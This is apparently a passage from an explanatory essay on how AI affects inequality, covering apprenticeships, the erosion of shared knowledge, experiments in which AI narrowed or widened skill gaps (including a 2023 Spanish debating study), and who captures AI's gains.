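Apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI if the ratio of a trained worker's output with AI to the output of AI alone is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*). Suppose AI alone produces work worth 100 an hour and a trained lawyer using it produces 300. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI raises the two figures to 150 and 360, both produce more, but the ratio falls to 2.4. Training then gets shorter, and further advances could end the apprenticeship altogether. In another version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo use the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI as the denominator, which gives nearly the same ratio.

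If the ratio is below 2.72, the guarantee no longer holds, but a firm may still keep training people. The ratio would also be hard to estimate for a real profession, since firms seldom know what their AI would produce unsupervised.

Garicano and Rayo's assumptions suggest that apprentices from poorer families would suffer most, though they don't compare apprentices by family wealth. Junior work lets people without money get training in exchange for their labour. If that work disappears, people whose families can pay for a longer degree or support them through an unpaid placement will have an advantage. Rayo suggests that universities could prepare students to start at a higher level, which would help poorer students only if they could afford to stay on. Kellogg Insight also mentions government grants or loans, and contracts under which apprentices accept lower pay for a long time after training.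 Such contracts would leave poorer apprentices with lower pay in return for training that richer ones could pay for upfront.

Firms can also differ in how much they teach. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) examines how technology changes which novices learn from which experts, and how that affects expertise and growth over generations. Two beginners with the same job title could end up with very different skills, depending on whom they worked with.

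### Knowledge that people build together

People who learn something for their own use often add to shared knowledge. A programmer who solves a rare problem and posts the answer online saves others the work of solving it, but gets little in return. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to this shared knowledge if AI gives people advice good enough that they stop learning.

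In the model in Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. The paper's example is an investor, who has to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can personally bear. People usually learn both at once. When AI agents supply the personal part, people make less effort to learn, and others never receive the general knowledge that effort would have produced.

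General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Each period, the stock follows the rule

knowledge next year = 1 ÷ (rate of change + 1 ÷ (knowledge now + new learning)).

In an invented example where the rate of change is 0.1 and knowledge and new learning are both 5, knowledge stays at 5. If AI cuts new learning to 2, knowledge falls to about 4.1 the next year and would eventually settle near 3.6 if new learning stayed at 2. But people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own circumstances, so they learn even less. Under some conditions, general knowledge keeps falling until none is left, even though each person's use of AI was sensible at the time.

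That collapse happens only if people are very sensitive to the rewards of learning. In the model, people who are already learning little would have to cut their effort by more than 4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the reward. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this sensitivity. It also criticises the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where knowledge still shrinks but doesn't vanish. AI systems now produce new mathematics, so the extension is closer to reality than the basic model, at least in that field.

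Acemoglu and colleagues find that people can be best off with AI advice of intermediate accuracy, and suggest making it less precise. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and favors their other remedy, which is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn.

The model makes no prediction about inequality within a community, because everyone in it is identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises this and the lack of overlapping generations. An older expert who enjoys teaching might preserve knowledge after it stops bringing other rewards. But the model implies that knowledge lasts better in larger communities, which pool more people's learning. Speakers of a small language, or members of a small profession, might therefore lose shared knowledge before others do.

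### The case that AI makes people more equal

Bigoni and colleagues ask whether AI is more like a crane, which lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, or a hammer, which gives the stronger person a bigger advantage. Most experiments on work suggest AI is more like a crane. Benzell and Myers (2025) list ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. AI narrowed the gap in seven: advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, taxi driving and customer support, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that beginners gained most. It widened the gap in investment analysis, running a business and debating.

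The usual explanation is that AI gives everyone roughly the same first draft, which helps poor writers a lot and good writers very little. Computers offer a partial precedent. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study of white people born in the United Kingdom between 1940 and 1984, which found that the spread of computers widened the productivity gap between graduates and others. Within each group, it narrowed the gap between people with higher and lower cognitive ability. Among graduates, lifetime earnings rose most for the less able. Much else changed in Britain over those decades, so the study can't isolate the effect of computers, and AI may not follow the same pattern.

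An experiment that finds a narrower gap today may also be a poor guide to the effects of better AI. Benzell and Myers model jobs that consist of several tasks, only some of which AI can do. Suppose a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their abilities at each. The stronger worker scores 9 on both tasks and the weaker one scores 4. AI can do only the first task, and workers use it when it is better than they are.

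| AI's ability at the first task | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The weaker worker benefits first, which narrows the gap. Once the AI is better than both workers at the first task, they differ only in the second, and every further improvement in the AI is worth more to whoever is better at that task. Whether this counts as growing inequality depends partly on the measure. The difference in output doubles from 3 to 6, but the stronger worker still produces 1.5 times as much as the weaker one.

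### The debating competition

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes the clearest experiment in which AI helped stronger people more. In spring 2023, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debated one another on questions such as whether the state should set rents. Nobody used AI in the first round. A randomly chosen half then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for later rounds, while the others could search the internet. Each debater spoke for five minutes in all, and three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording.

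Overall, students with ChatGPT scored 2.2 per cent higher, which could easily be due to chance. The averages conceal a split.

| | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Students with a merit scholarship | +12% |
| Students without one | +1.7%, not statistically significant |
| Top half in the first round | +5.2% (0.47 SD) |
| Bottom half in the first round | no gain |

The stronger students improved on four of the judges' five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and how well they rebutted their opponents. The weaker students improved mainly in clarity. Roldán-Monés suggests that the weaker students could use ChatGPT to organise a speech but were less able to tell its good material from its bad. Debaters also can't simply paste in an answer, because their opponents may say something unexpected.

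The groups were small, and the AI was a 2023 model. Fewer than half of the students had used it before, so some of the weaker students' difficulty may have come from inexperience with the tool. Roldán-Monés treats the scholarship as a measure of innate ability, but it may also reflect good schooling. The experiment measured assisted performance, so it doesn't show whether anyone got better or worse at debating without AI.

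Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, propose a rule that fits both this result and the one from customer support. Under this rule, AI narrows gaps where workers differ in how well they predict, for instance, which reply will solve a customer's problem. It widens gaps where workers differ in judgement, meaning how well they weigh the value of possible outcomes. The rule is useful but hard to apply in advance, because most jobs require both prediction and judgement. It also depends on AI remaining worse than skilled people at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

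Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to favour more able people when time is short, because asking good questions and checking the answers take time. They expect less able people to catch up when there is no time limit. The experiment they propose to test this would help explain why results differ between a debate and a writing task.

### Equal output with unequal skills or incomes

Most of the evidence that AI equalises people measures how well they perform while using it. People who perform almost equally well with AI, like Tom and Maya, can still be far apart without it. In the Chinese county, pupils' own skills did become more equal on the monthly exams, but this was because the strongest pupils lost most.

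More equal output does not guarantee more equal pay. Suppose an expert produces 100 units of value a day and a beginner produces 50, and AI adds 100 to each. The expert's output falls from twice the beginner's to only a third more. If AI is cheap and every firm can buy it, competition may pass most of the gain on to workers and customers. If one company owns the AI and can charge for everything it adds, the expert still earns 100 and the beginner 50, while the owner takes 200.

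*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents a formal model of this conflict. As AI evens out performance, skill differences affect pay less, and more of the value goes to those who own data, computing power and ways of reaching customers. Far fewer people own these than have useful skills. In the model, total inequality can rise or fall, depending on whether AI is proprietary or widely available, how concentrated the ownership of these assets is, and how firms share their profits. Sharing profits with employees doesn't always reduce inequality, because it can raise pay at the firms with the best AI while workers elsewhere fall behind.

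Chen and Meng don't claim to know which outcome is more likely. They show that existing data on pay by occupation can't be used to determine this, because the model's predictions are about individual tasks within a job.

They also predict that employers will rely more on degrees and other credentials. If every applicant submits an excellent report, employers can no longer tell from the reports who is capable. Relying on credentials would favour people who can afford more education, even if it had taught them nothing the job requires. No evidence yet shows that AI has had this effect. Employers could instead test applicants without AI. Unassisted skill would then help people get hired again, though it might not matter once they had the job.

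### Whether a small elite will keep its thinking skills

Some writers expect a small, educated group to keep thinking for itself while most people lose the ability. Hedoin, in *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, argues that reading and writing well may become more valuable as they become rarer, because someone has to correct AI systems and supply them with new material, and some people will still want work by humans. The minority who meet this demand will keep practising and may even improve with AI's help. Hedoin considers the resulting gap worse than a gap in income because it affects people's ability to run their own lives.

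In Hanushek and colleagues' German data, people who often used their reading and arithmetic kept those skills better than people who seldom did. If AI takes over the reading in some jobs but not in others, the gap in skills could grow. Puri and Veldkamp suggest that mental ability could pay better if it became scarce, or that people might exercise it for pleasure, as they now go to the gym because few jobs keep them fit. People with more money and free time would probably find such exercise easier.

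The direct evidence is weak. Hedoin mentions the widening gap between high- and low-performing students as a hint, but concedes that it is too early for an informed assessment. That gap did widen in the latest PISA results, but pupils from advantaged families lost the most ground in reading. If educated families were protecting their children, one would expect the opposite. Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible mental decline caused by AI as an open hypothesis, and an elite of this kind could form only if the majority suffered a lasting decline.

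Education may be a poor guide to who would lose the most skill. A professor who has AI write everything may lose more writing skill than a nurse who writes careful notes every day.

Scarce skills would make the elite rich only if employers needed them. In the checking example, the better worker's advantage disappears once the AI makes few enough mistakes. People who could still think well without AI would then have a useful ability, but they might not earn more for it.
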